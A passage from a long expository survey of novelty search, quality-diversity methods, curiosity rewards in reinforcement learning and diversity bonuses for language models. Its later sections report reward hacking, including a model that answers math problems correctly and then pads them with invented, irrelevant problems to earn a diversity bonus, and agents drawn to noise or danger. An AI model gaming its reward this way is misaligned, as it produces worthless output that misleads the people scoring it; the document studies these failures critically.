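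A standard can also be too strict. If no candidate in the first generation meets it, they all score zero, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing among them.

Many researchers add novelty to a task score instead. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this "novelty-augmented optimization", as opposed to pure novelty search. Adding the two scores lets a lot of novelty make up for a poor result, as in Kim and Runco's creativity scores. Suppose the goal is at $(9,9)$ and a robot's task score is 100 minus its distance from the goal. The robot in the corridor gets 95 for the task and 5 for novelty, a total of 100. The robot outside gets 56 and 54, a total of 110, so it wins. Halving the weight on novelty changes the totals to about 97 and 83, so the robot in the corridor wins. The designer therefore has to judge how much novelty is worth relative to progress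 on the task.

A person can also supply this judgment during the search. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2012) say that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. They combine it with a human who picks out promising candidates, much as visitors to Picbreeder did.

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), Brant and Stanley kept the minimal standard but dropped the novelty score. They evolved mazes and robots together. A robot could reproduce only if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce only if at least one robot solved it. An unsolvable maze would therefore leave no descendants, even if it were new. A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes, along with robots that could solve them. The method didn't require a behavior space, but Brant and Stanley still had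 to decide that a good maze is one that a robot can solve.

### Which features count as different

Kistemaker and Whiteson studied the choice of features in a puzzle simple enough to rule out most other explanations. Each candidate is a set of four points on a 100 by 100 grid. All the points start in the corner $(0,0)$, and the aim is to get the first point to the opposite corner, $(99,99)$. The other three points are irrelevant. They ran novelty search 70 times for each description of behavior, with up to 2 million evaluations per run.

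| Description of behavior | Result over 70 runs |
|---|---|
| first point, with positions that mirror each other across the line from start to goal counted as the same | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| first point | 63,440 evaluations on average |
| first point and two irrelevant points | 21 runs failed |
| all four points | 29 runs failed |
| first point, with positions that mirror each other across the other diagonal counted as the same | 64 runs failed |

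The irrelevant points hurt because a candidate can score well by moving them while the first point stays in place. Treating some positions as the same shrinks the behavior space, but whether this helps depends on which positions are merged. Mirroring across one diagonal merges points such as $(20,60)$ and $(60,20)$, which are equally far from the goal, so the search loses nothing by ignoring the difference, and it needed less than half as many evaluations. Mirroring across the other diagonal shrinks the space by the same amount, but it gives the start and the goal the same description, so a candidate that reaches the goal looks as if it had never moved.

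According to Kistemaker and Whiteson, the ideal description would make two candidates look the same if their descendants had the same chances of reaching each level of fitness. But anyone who could calculate those chances would already know how good every candidate was and would not need to search. They conclude that finding good features may be as hard as solving the original problem. They also find it ironic that novelty search, which is supposed to work independently of fitness, relies on prior knowledge about it. The designer only has to know which features affect fitness, though, not how.

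Lehman and Stanley found something similar in the hard maze. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal. A crude description worked much better if it distinguished between distant places. With the maze divided into just 16 squares, novelty search took about three times as long as usual but still found solutions.

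In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) tried to evolve groups of robots that could survive by using a charging station. When the behavior space included extra features that had little to do with the task, such as average movement and distance from the station, novelty search could keep finding new combinations without any robots surviving. It performed better with two features directly related to fitness. In another of their tasks, however, novelty search did well despite an enlarged behavior space, so extra features don't always make it fail.

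*Agent Spaces* (2021) describes this reliance on human input as a weakness, because the exploration and diversity the search achieves then depend on the beliefs of whoever chose the features. This is a fair criticism of a general-purpose search method, and it applies equally to novelty as a final goal, because someone still has to decide which differences count.

### Novelty search in 400 dimensions

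Novelty search can work in a very large behavior space, even when many of the differences it rewards are irrelevant. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times during its attempt at the hard maze. Each position has two coordinates, so the behavior space had 400 dimensions. Every slightly different route now counted as new, but novelty search still solved the maze about as quickly as before.

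They credit this to the way their networks grow. The search starts with small networks, which tend to produce simple, regular behavior, so it finds sensible routes before chaotic ones.

Kistemaker and Whiteson offer another explanation. A robot's positions at different moments are correlated, especially in narrow corridors, so the 400 numbers contain far fewer than 400 independent pieces of information. They compared a description that used only the final position with one that used eight positions. In the hard maze, where the correlation was high, the extra positions made no significant difference. In the medium maze, where it was lower, they slowed the search down. But in a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, eight positions worked much better than one. Kistemaker and Whiteson call this result puzzling, and suspect that many different routes in that maze ended in nearly the same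 place.

The 400-dimensional test refutes the claim that novelty search fails in any large behavior space. But all 200 positions in that test were inside a closed maze, so it doesn't show that novelty search can succeed without an environment that limits the possible behaviors. In the version of the maze with two walls missing, novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs, even though the behavior space had only two dimensions.

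In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune answered the related criticism that novelty search just tries things until something works. They took 50 robots that novelty search had bred to solve the hard maze and put them in a larger, unfamiliar one. These robots immediately explored more of it than robots with random networks. When they continued the evolution with a goal in the new maze, the experienced robots' descendants found the goal significantly faster for 10 of 14 goal positions.

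This is convincing evidence that novelty search can build up skills. But robots from fitness-based search explored about equally well, so the skills weren't unique to novelty search. All the robots in both groups had also been chosen from thousands of others for solving the hard maze, which was the original goal.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux and Laflaquière, 2020) shows that novelty search favors candidates whose offspring vary widely in behavior, even when the range of possible behaviors is limited. Such candidates can help a population adapt when a problem changes. The chosen features determine what counts as variation, just as they determine what counts as novel.

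### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods look for many different kinds of solution and measure the quality of each one separately. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses features, divides the behavior space into cells, and defines a measure of quality. For walking robots, the features might be height and number of legs, and the quality might be speed.
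2. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random and makes a slightly altered copy of its occupant.
3. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches the copy's behavior.
4. The copy takes that cell if it is empty or if the current occupant has lower quality.

After many rounds, the collection contains the fastest short four-legged robot found, the fastest tall two-legged one, and so on. A slower robot can't replace a faster one of the same kind just by being new.

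However, candidates compete only within cells, so the quality measure selects the best candidate of each kind without testing whether anyone wants that kind. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) explain in *Quality Diversity* that these methods treat all parts of the behavior space as equally important. If the grid covers the empty ground outside the maze, a robot that stops at $(40,40)$ can keep its cell forever, because every rival for that cell is equally far from the goal.

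Pugh and colleagues tested these methods in mazes with several routes to the goal. They wanted robots that solved the maze while facing in different directions. They split each robot's attempt into five periods and recorded whether it mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ cells. A robot that solved the maze had a quality of 1,000, and a run's score was the total quality over all the cells.

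In the easiest maze, most runs of MAP-Elites scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, even though they had filled every cell and so would have had perfect scores by a count of filled cells. Many of their robots never left the dead end around the starting point and only drove in different patterns inside it.

On two harder mazes, ordinary fitness-based search was better at reaching the goal than every method that looked only for variety in the direction robots faced, but worse than every method that looked for variety in their final position. Pugh and colleagues call final position an "aligned" feature because a robot that keeps reaching new places must eventually reach the goal. Direction is unaligned, since a robot can face every way without going anywhere. They point out that the variety people find interesting is usually unaligned. Someone may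 want to see robots with different numbers of legs, for example, but adding legs doesn't automatically make a robot walk better. Their solution was to use both kinds of feature at once, and a method that did so was among the best in all three mazes at finding good robots of many kinds.

The quality measure is itself a proxy, and a search can exploit it. When researchers used an image classifier's confidence as the quality measure, MAP-Elites produced images that fooled the classifier.

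### Searching for programs with language models

Since 2025, many researchers have used novelty criteria in systems that evolve computer programs. Instead of mutating programs at random, these systems use a language model to read an existing program and propose a changed version. The model often proposes a program very similar to one the system already has, and testing it can take a lot of computation.

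In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) filter out these near-copies. Their system represents each program's content as a list of numbers and compares it with earlier programs. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model can check whether the difference is meaningful. They tested the filter on fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The similarity filter improved the search a lot, while the language model's check helped only a little. The whole system beat the result of AlphaEvolve, an earlier program-writing system from Google DeepMind, within 150 evaluations.

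Lange and colleagues also use a kind of novelty to choose which programs to build on. Each program gets a weight

$$w_i = s_i \times \frac{1}{1 + N_i}$$

where $s_i$ is high for programs that perform well and $N_i$ is the number of offspring the program already has. A program with three offspring has a quarter of the weight of an equally good one with none. Since the formula multiplies the two factors, a program whose $s_i$ is close to zero stays unlikely to become a parent even if nobody has tried it before.

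A trivial change, such as an added comment, can make a program look new. The system in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) therefore removes programs that differ only in comments or spacing, and keeps small structural variations only if they perform noticeably better. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) compares what programs do when they run, rather than how their code reads. Encouraging variety in what programs do improved the efficiency and final results of existing search methods.

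Other systems use features that have almost nothing to do with value. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for retrieving documents, sorts programs into a MAP-Elites grid by the length of their code and how much their text differs from that of other programs. A program padded with pointless lines could fill an empty cell. This does little harm, because a separate test measures how well each program retrieves documents, and the designers want the program that does best on it. *SpecEvo* (2026) also keeps a varied archive, based on eight statistics of program structure, but returns only the highest-scoring program.

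More novelty doesn't necessarily improve these searches. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning short routes between cities and finding equations that fit data. They analyzed about 72,000 candidate solutions. Neither the average novelty of a model's candidates nor their initial novelty predicted the quality of the final result. The best predictor was how often the model improved on the best solution so far. Novelty made such improvements more likely only when the search stayed concentrated around good solutions. On one route-planning task, Mistral-7B-Instruct kept producing very different routes without getting much better, while Gemini-1.5-Pro, which had started at a similar level, steadily improved.

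This fits with the results of Lange and colleagues, because discarding near-copies is a much weaker policy than seeking as much novelty as possible. However, the study compared models that happened to differ in novelty and never rewarded novelty itself, so some other difference between the models could explain the pattern. It also used old models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and current models may behave differently.

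*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues for a signal that doesn't depend on hand-picked features. The idea comes from fuzz testing, in which a tool looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. The tool keeps inputs that reach parts of the code earlier inputs didn't, and it can record this "coverage" automatically. But the paper acknowledges that the choice of program and recording tools still determines what can count as new. Fuzz testing also needs a separate check for whether an input has revealed a bug, since most new paths through a program are harmless and uninteresting.

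Lange and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their system, which works only on problems with a well-defined numerical objective that a person has specified. They hope that later systems will generate their own objectives. These systems would also need a way to tell worthwhile objectives from merely new ones.

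## Experiments with curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

Novelty search compares finished attempts to select which candidates reproduce. Reinforcement learning researchers instead reward a single agent for novelty at every step as it learns. Schmidhuber tried this in 1991, but most of the evidence comes from experiments since 2018 in video games and simulated mazes.

### Why researchers add a second reward

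An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in rooms full of traps, even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves that room once every few million.

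Designers can fill the gap with small rewards for partial progress, but they have to work these out by hand for every task. An intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, avoids this work. The total reward at time $t$ is then

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$$

where $e_t$ is the task reward, $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. Curiosity is a search aid if there is a task reward to find. If $e_t$ is always zero, curiosity is the agent's only goal.

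### Four kinds of curiosity reward

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on how often the agent has visited a state $s$. If $n(s)$ is the number of visits, a common choice is

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

A count-based curiosity reward equals one divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited a state, so the agent receives 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth. This works on a small grid, but in a video game almost every screen differs from earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so nearly every count stays at 1. Researchers therefore estimate counts from how similar a screen is to earlier ones.

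A second kind of reward is the prediction error, as in Schmidhuber's original proposal. The agent trains a model $f$ to predict what it will observe after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and its reward is the size of the mistake:

$$i_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Predicting a shorter description of the screen worked better. One way to get such a description is to train a network to infer which action the agent took between two screens, since the description can then leave out whatever the agent doesn't affect.

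Random network distillation, the third kind, uses two networks. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers, and the agent's reward is its error:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The first network's outputs are arbitrary, but the second network predicts them well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on others, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a screen is. The method would fail with a perfect optimizer, because the second network could learn to copy the first exactly and would then make no errors, even on new screens. In tests on handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues found that ordinary training doesn't generalize that well. The error on a digit fell only as they added examples of that digit to the training data.

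The fourth kind rewards the agent for what it learns. Learning progress is the drop in the model's expected error after an update:

$$i_t = E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}$$

Information gain is closely related. It measures, in bits, how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works. Suppose an agent knows that a button always shows the same digit but doesn't know whether that digit is 0 or 1. The first press yields one bit and later presses yield nothing.

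Nobody can calculate information gain exactly for a large neural network, so researchers often train $M$ predictors from different random starting points and reward the agent for visiting places where their predictions $\mu_k$ disagree:

$$i_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \lVert \mu_k - \bar\mu \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. If five untrained predictors guess 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, this reward is 0.08. Once they have all learned the right answer, it is zero.

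### The noisy TV in numbers

In a hypothetical world with two squares, one shows the result of a fresh coin flip on every visit, coded as 0 or 1, and the other always shows 1. The agent's model starts by guessing 0.5 for both. On the coin square, this is already the best possible guess, though it is always wrong by 0.5. On the other square, each visit halves the gap between the guess and the truth.

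| Visit | Squared error, coin | Squared error, fixed square | Learning progress, coin | Learning progress, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0469 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.0117 |
| 10 | 0.25 | almost 0 | 0 | almost 0 |

In a thousand visits to each, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets a total of 250 from the coin and about 0.33 from the fixed square. It would stay at the coin even if there were an endless supply of new fixed squares, because the first visit to each gives 0.25, the same as one more coin flip, and the agent would have to walk there. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets nothing from the coin and a total of 0.25 from the fixed square, so it learns the fixed square and then moves on.

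Random network distillation also soon stops rewarding the coin, because there are only two possible screens and the second network learns the right numbers for both. But a screen with 200 random black or white pixels can show $2^{200}$ different pictures, so practically every one the agent sees is new. Visit counts have the same problem if the picture on the screen is part of the state.

The table makes learning progress look easier to measure than it is, because it uses the expected error, which a real agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent instead measures its error on a single flip, before and after learning from that flip. The coin lands on 1, so the error is 0.25. The model moves a tenth of the way toward that result, from 0.5 to 0.55, and its error on the same flip falls to 0.2025. The agent measures this as progress of 0.0475, even though its guess has become slightly worse, with the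 expected error on the next flip rising from 0.25 to 0.2525. If the model keeps adjusting by a tenth each time, every flip produces false progress, and the agent has the noisy TV problem again.

### Playing games out of curiosity alone

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the task reward from 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and trained agents on prediction error alone. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal a lot about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that earns one point for each step it stays alive will get a high game score without any reward for hitting bricks.

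The curious agents scored higher than an agent acting at random in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen. Random play is a weak baseline, but some agents did much better. One got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., finding secret rooms and defeating bosses. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well.

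Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matched the score because good game designers keep players interested by showing them new things as they advance. In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product of making the screen harder to predict. Curiosity didn't help where exploration had little to do with the score or the agent explored inefficiently. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, for example, curious agents did worse than random ones.

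These results are therefore weaker evidence for curiosity as a final goal than they appear, because the designers had already arranged for new things to coincide with progress. Similarly, the outer walls of Lehman and Stanley's maze made it hard for a robot to reach new places without learning to steer.

A curiosity reward can lead agents away from the purpose of a game. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator, the program that runs the game, began cycling through random background colors and stopped responding to the players. The agents had learned to hit the ball well, but their reward gave neither of them a reason to win.

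None of these games had an obvious noisy TV, so Burda and colleagues tested one in a simulated maze with nine rooms and a single reward at the far end. Without the TV, agents with only the task reward never found the goal, whereas agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a TV and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

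### Montezuma's Revenge

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports an unintended case of the noisy-TV problem. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves, researchers often have the emulator repeat the previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room then can't tell whether its next step will take it through the door. The whole screen changes if it does, so the prediction error is large either way. An agent rewarded for this error went back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward.

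With random network distillation added to the task reward, the average score rose to 8,152, well above the human average of 4,753. Burda and colleagues changed only what the second network had to predict, so this is good evidence that the type of curiosity reward matters. But on Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards, the agent found no positive reward with either type of curiosity.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also reports runs of its method without the task reward. One run reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and four out of five runs had a best score of 6,700. But the agents didn't keep scoring that highly. They picked up keys and opened doors because this led to new rooms, and stopped once it became repetitive. Anyone who wanted a high score would have had to stop the training at the right moment.

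Some agents had a task reward as well as a curiosity reward. Once they had collected everything they knew how to get, they jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, stepped between laser beams and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suspect that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to get into, so the agent has seen relatively few of them. This is harmless in a video game, but a robot rewarded for novelty might seek out dangerous places such as the edge of a staircase.

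The agents also struggled to give up a small novelty now for a larger one later. The first level has four keys and six locked doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. The last room is behind two of the doors, so a player has to save two keys and leave two easier doors shut. Opening a door immediately gives the agent points and novelty, and the agents only rarely found the better plan.

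### A noisy room in a four-room maze

In random network distillation, the first network always gives the same output for the same screen. This was supposed to avoid the noisy TV, but later experiments show that it isn't enough. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares random network distillation with an agent that has no novelty reward. That agent learns which situations tend to lead to which others, and heads for places that its model represents as similar to the goal. When it visits a place and doesn't find the goal, its model represents that place as less similar to the goal, so the agent tries somewhere else.

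Both agents started in the top-left corner of a four-room maze and had to reach the bottom-right corner. The maze has 121 cells. In the noisy version, the agent's observation in the bottom-left room included an extra number, drawn at random at every step. If each range of this number is counted as a separate cell, the noisy maze has 371 cells, 250 of which exist only because of the noise.

The random-network agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-directed agent, even after it had found the goal. It visited 91% of the 371 cells, while the goal-directed agent visited 36%. In the ordinary maze, the random-network agent visited 82% and the goal-directed agent 90%, so a general tendency to wander more doesn't fully explain the difference.

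Noise modestly reduced both agents' success rates. The random-network agent reached the goal in 90% of attempts without noise, and its success rate fell by about 11%. The goal-directed agent's rate started at 98% and fell by about 8%. The random-network agent's reward weighted reaching the goal twice as heavily as novelty, which may have limited the harm. The two agents also use different learning algorithms, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the novelty reward.

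### Subtracting the noise

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) start with the idea of rewarding the agent at each step for how much its model's predictions improve across everything it has seen so far. Computing this reward would take far too long, but most of the terms cancel when they add up the rewards over a whole training run without discounting later ones. This leaves, for each observation, the model's error when the agent made the observation, minus the error the model would have on it at the end of training.

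The agent doesn't know that final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. The reward is

$$i_t = e(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

where $e$ is the current error and $\phi$ is the critic's estimate of the error that will never go away. For the coin this is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. For a new fixed square it is $0.25 - 0$, so the agent gets the full reward for a mistake it can correct. Estimating how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it, so the critic can be useful long before the model is any good.

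The test used a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each with a screen of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same pattern. In the right half, the screen shows fresh random pixels on every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's final error on the predictable half, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error |
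|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 |
| Random network distillation, given only the agent's position | 2.220 |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 |
| Learning progress measured on a single observation | 2.939 |
| Visit counts | 5.588 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.842 |
| Prediction error | 7.114 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learned almost nothing about the predictable half, because it soon spent all its time among the random screens. Random network distillation did well or badly depending on whether its agent could observe those screens. The critic's agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the predictable half, compared with 43% for random movement.

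Rewarding learning progress did worse than random movement when progress was measured on single observations. Bhaskara and Wang blame the unreliability of a single sample, which fits the false progress in the coin example. The result for visit counts is harder to explain, since that agent spread its visits widely. Random movement is also unusually effective here because the grid has no walls. A small world that is half noise can't show how well the critic would work on rich images, which they acknowledge they haven't tested.

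### Noise that the agent can switch on

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tests agents both with noise confined to a room they can leave and with a noisy TV they can control remotely from anywhere. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring, also uses a second network, but this one estimates the expected error of the model's previous version. The reward is that estimate minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the estimate averages over many observations, the method largely avoids the false progress that comes from comparing errors on a single observation. The paper proves that, under some simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

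Researchers tested Learning Progress Monitoring against other methods in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it chose to stand still. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents using any other method both times. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from past states did slightly better than Learning Progress Monitoring.

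Another experiment used MountainCar, a task in which an agent drives a car out of a valley, without its usual reward. It measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered. In a noisy version, one action froze the car and returned random readings.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
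| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Hou and colleagues correctly emphasize that their method lost the least, about 12% of its original coverage, but it also started with less coverage than several of the others. Its lead under noise is small compared with the variation among its five runs, so it may not reliably beat disagreement on this task. The collapse in the last row is much too large to dismiss. Features that ignore whatever the agent can't affect don't protect against noise that the agent's own action produces.

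Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, focused their tests on this kind of noise. Their method, Conditional Information Gain, trains five predictors and rewards the agent when they disagree, as the earlier method Plan2Explore does. It then subtracts whatever the earlier steps of the agent's planned route would already have revealed, so five steps down the same unexplored corridor don't each earn the full reward.

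One study compared seven methods on twelve tasks with no task reward. Three of the tasks were small grid worlds in which the agent had to open doors, fetch keys or move obstacles. These also contained a distractor, either the floor or an orb, which changed color at random only when the agent tried to drop something, an action that was otherwise useless. The agent could therefore control when the colors changed but not which colors appeared.

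When noise was added, Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore still solved all three tasks. The success rates of the other five methods, including random network distillation and prediction error, fell to almost zero. Without noise, one of those five had solved the hardest task about twice as often as Conditional Information Gain. A method's ranking in a clean environment may therefore poorly predict its performance in a noisy one.

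The results were less clear-cut on a puzzle with nine buttons, where pressing the center button also changed the robot's colors. Random network distillation kept most of its coverage despite this noise. The best method multiplied disagreement by a reward for variety within an episode, and it did better with the noise than without it. Joseph and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for this.

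They also say that rewards based on disagreement are immune to such noise by construction, because all the predictors should settle on the same average. This holds in the long run, but the predictors may take a while to settle, and until then they also disagree about the noise. This may be why the disagreement reward lost a third of its coverage in MountainCar.

Taken together, the experiments support different fixes for different kinds of noise:

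| Reward | Where it held up | Where it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | many ordinary games | the TV in the maze; the random half of the grid; noise triggered by the agent |
| Random network distillation | the grid, when it saw only positions; the noisy button puzzle | the grid, when it saw pixels; three grid-world tasks with triggered noise |
| Disagreement among predictors | the same three grid-world tasks | partly, in noisy MountainCar |
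| Learning Progress Monitoring | the noisy wall and the triggered photographs | a mild loss in noisy MountainCar |
| Curiosity-Critic | the random half of the grid | no test with triggered noise |

### What can be learned but isn't worth learning

All these fixes address one failure, in which an agent focuses on something it can't learn. An agent can also fail by focusing on something it can learn but that nobody has any reason to know. Better noise filters don't help with this second failure, because there is no noise to remove.

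The calculation from the coin example also applies here. Suppose a wall displays 10,000 fixed, arbitrary binary digits, and a notebook nearby contains 20 yes-or-no facts about how to treat a disease. An agent that starts with a guess of 0.5 for each item earns 0.25 in learning progress for each one it learns, so its total reward is 2,500 for the wall and 5 for the notebook. Information gain gives the same ratio, with 10,000 bits for the wall and 20 for the notebook. So does the critic's reward, because the agent can eventually eliminate its error on every item.

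Unlike a noisy TV, the wall holds a finite amount of new information, so an agent with enough time would get to the notebook as well. But the world contains an enormous amount of learnable trivia, such as the position of every pebble on a beach. An agent can also create more, as with the device that produces endless compression progress by revealing new encryption keys.

Bastankhah and colleagues came close to testing this failure in their second experiment. They added a third dimension to the four-room maze, in which the agent could move freely, with no walls or noise. The start and the goal were both at height zero, so the agent had no reason to go up. The random-network agent still explored 65% of the 1,331 cells, while the goal-directed agent explored 40%. The experiment didn't include a learning-progress agent, which might have stopped exploring the added dimension sooner because moving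 up works the same way at every height. But if the maze had shown a different arbitrary picture at each height, such an agent would have had more to learn and kept exploring for much longer.

Most of the other experiments can't detect this failure because they score it as success. In the grid built by Bhaskara and Wang, the best agent learns the most about 450 patterns of arbitrary pixels. In the button puzzle, a perfect score means producing all 512 combinations of lights. These are reasonable ways to compare exploration methods, but an agent that did equally well outside these experiments might have learned nothing anyone wanted to know. The grid worlds with doors and keys are better in this respect because the researchers counted how often the agent completed a task they had chosen.

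In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, apply the same tradition to agents built on language models. They argue that such agents mostly try varied actions without improving a lasting model of their surroundings. They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, learns from what happens, chooses actions for what it will learn from them, and retains the results. In their example, an agent studying a new material keeps several hypotheses and runs whichever experiment best distinguishes among them.

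In that example, a person has already decided that the material is worth studying. For open-ended research, Amayuelas and colleagues add a fifth requirement, that the agent choose for itself what to investigate. They point out that a game or maze determines what there is to predict, but nothing does in an open-ended setting. An agent could satisfy all five requirements while studying something trivial, such as the scratches on a laboratory bench, by forming hypotheses about how each one got there and designing excellent experiments to test them.

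## Reported cases of programs earning novelty rewards with worthless output

Language models have earned novelty rewards with junk in experiments not designed to provoke this. Researchers add such rewards because reinforcement learning tends to make these models repetitive. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on an ordinary reward named Tokyo 97 times out of 100 when asked to recommend a city. A common remedy is a diversity bonus, which rewards the model for answering differently from its other attempts at the same question.

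### Correct answers followed by padding

The effect of a novelty bonus depends on how it measures difference. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for the average distance between its answers, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of 100 recommendations. If two of four answers name one city and two name a very different one, four of the six pairs are far apart, so the average is high even though the model names only two cities.

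Their own method uses a measure that penalizes such duplicates. A second network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and the diversity score is the determinant of the table of similarities between the embeddings. For two answers with similarity $s$, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, this is

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

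Two identical answers score 0 and two unrelated ones score 1. With this measure the model recommended 11 different cities.

Chen and colleagues then applied the method to grade-school math problems. They first rewarded correct final answers, which a program can check, and added the diversity bonus. The model learned to solve the problem and then write something irrelevant. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the task is to find her total. The model correctly answered 110, then wrote a multiple-choice question about the last digits of powers of 5 and began to solve it.

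The padding worked because the checker tested only the final answer, while the diversity score was computed from the whole text. Suppose two ordinary solutions have a similarity of 0.95, and padding lowers it to 0.4. In training, Chen and colleagues used a softened version of the score, which for two answers with similarity $s$ is $\log(4 - s^2)$. Padding therefore raises the score from about 1.13 to 1.35, and the answer is still correct.

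Researchers tried multiplying the novelty bonus by the similarity between the response and the question, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model then stayed superficially on topic. After correctly working out that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to five hours a week, it made up a problem that the question hadn't asked, about how many minutes Bobby has to walk his dog. Only the name and the minutes matched the question.

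The padding stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the checker with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. A reward model reads the whole response, so an irrelevant second problem can lower its score. If $\Delta D$ is the diversity that padding adds, $\Delta Q$ is the quality score it costs, and $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity, padding pays when

$$\alpha \, \Delta D > \Delta Q$$

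With the checker, $\Delta Q$ is zero, so any increase in diversity raises the reward. With the reward model, padding raises the reward only if the weighted gain in diversity is larger than the loss in quality.

This protection can fail if diversity is weighted too heavily. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the diversity term on a set of general instructions, the share of distinct words across responses rose from 0.28 to 0.57, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44, even though a reward model still scored every response. At their usual settings, the bonus raised the share of the math problems that the model solved within ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt.

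### A second case, with a bonus for correct answers only

In the case of Gretchen's coins, the model could in principle have earned the diversity bonus with a wrong answer too. Restricting the bonus to correct answers would prevent that, but the padded answer would still have qualified because it was correct.

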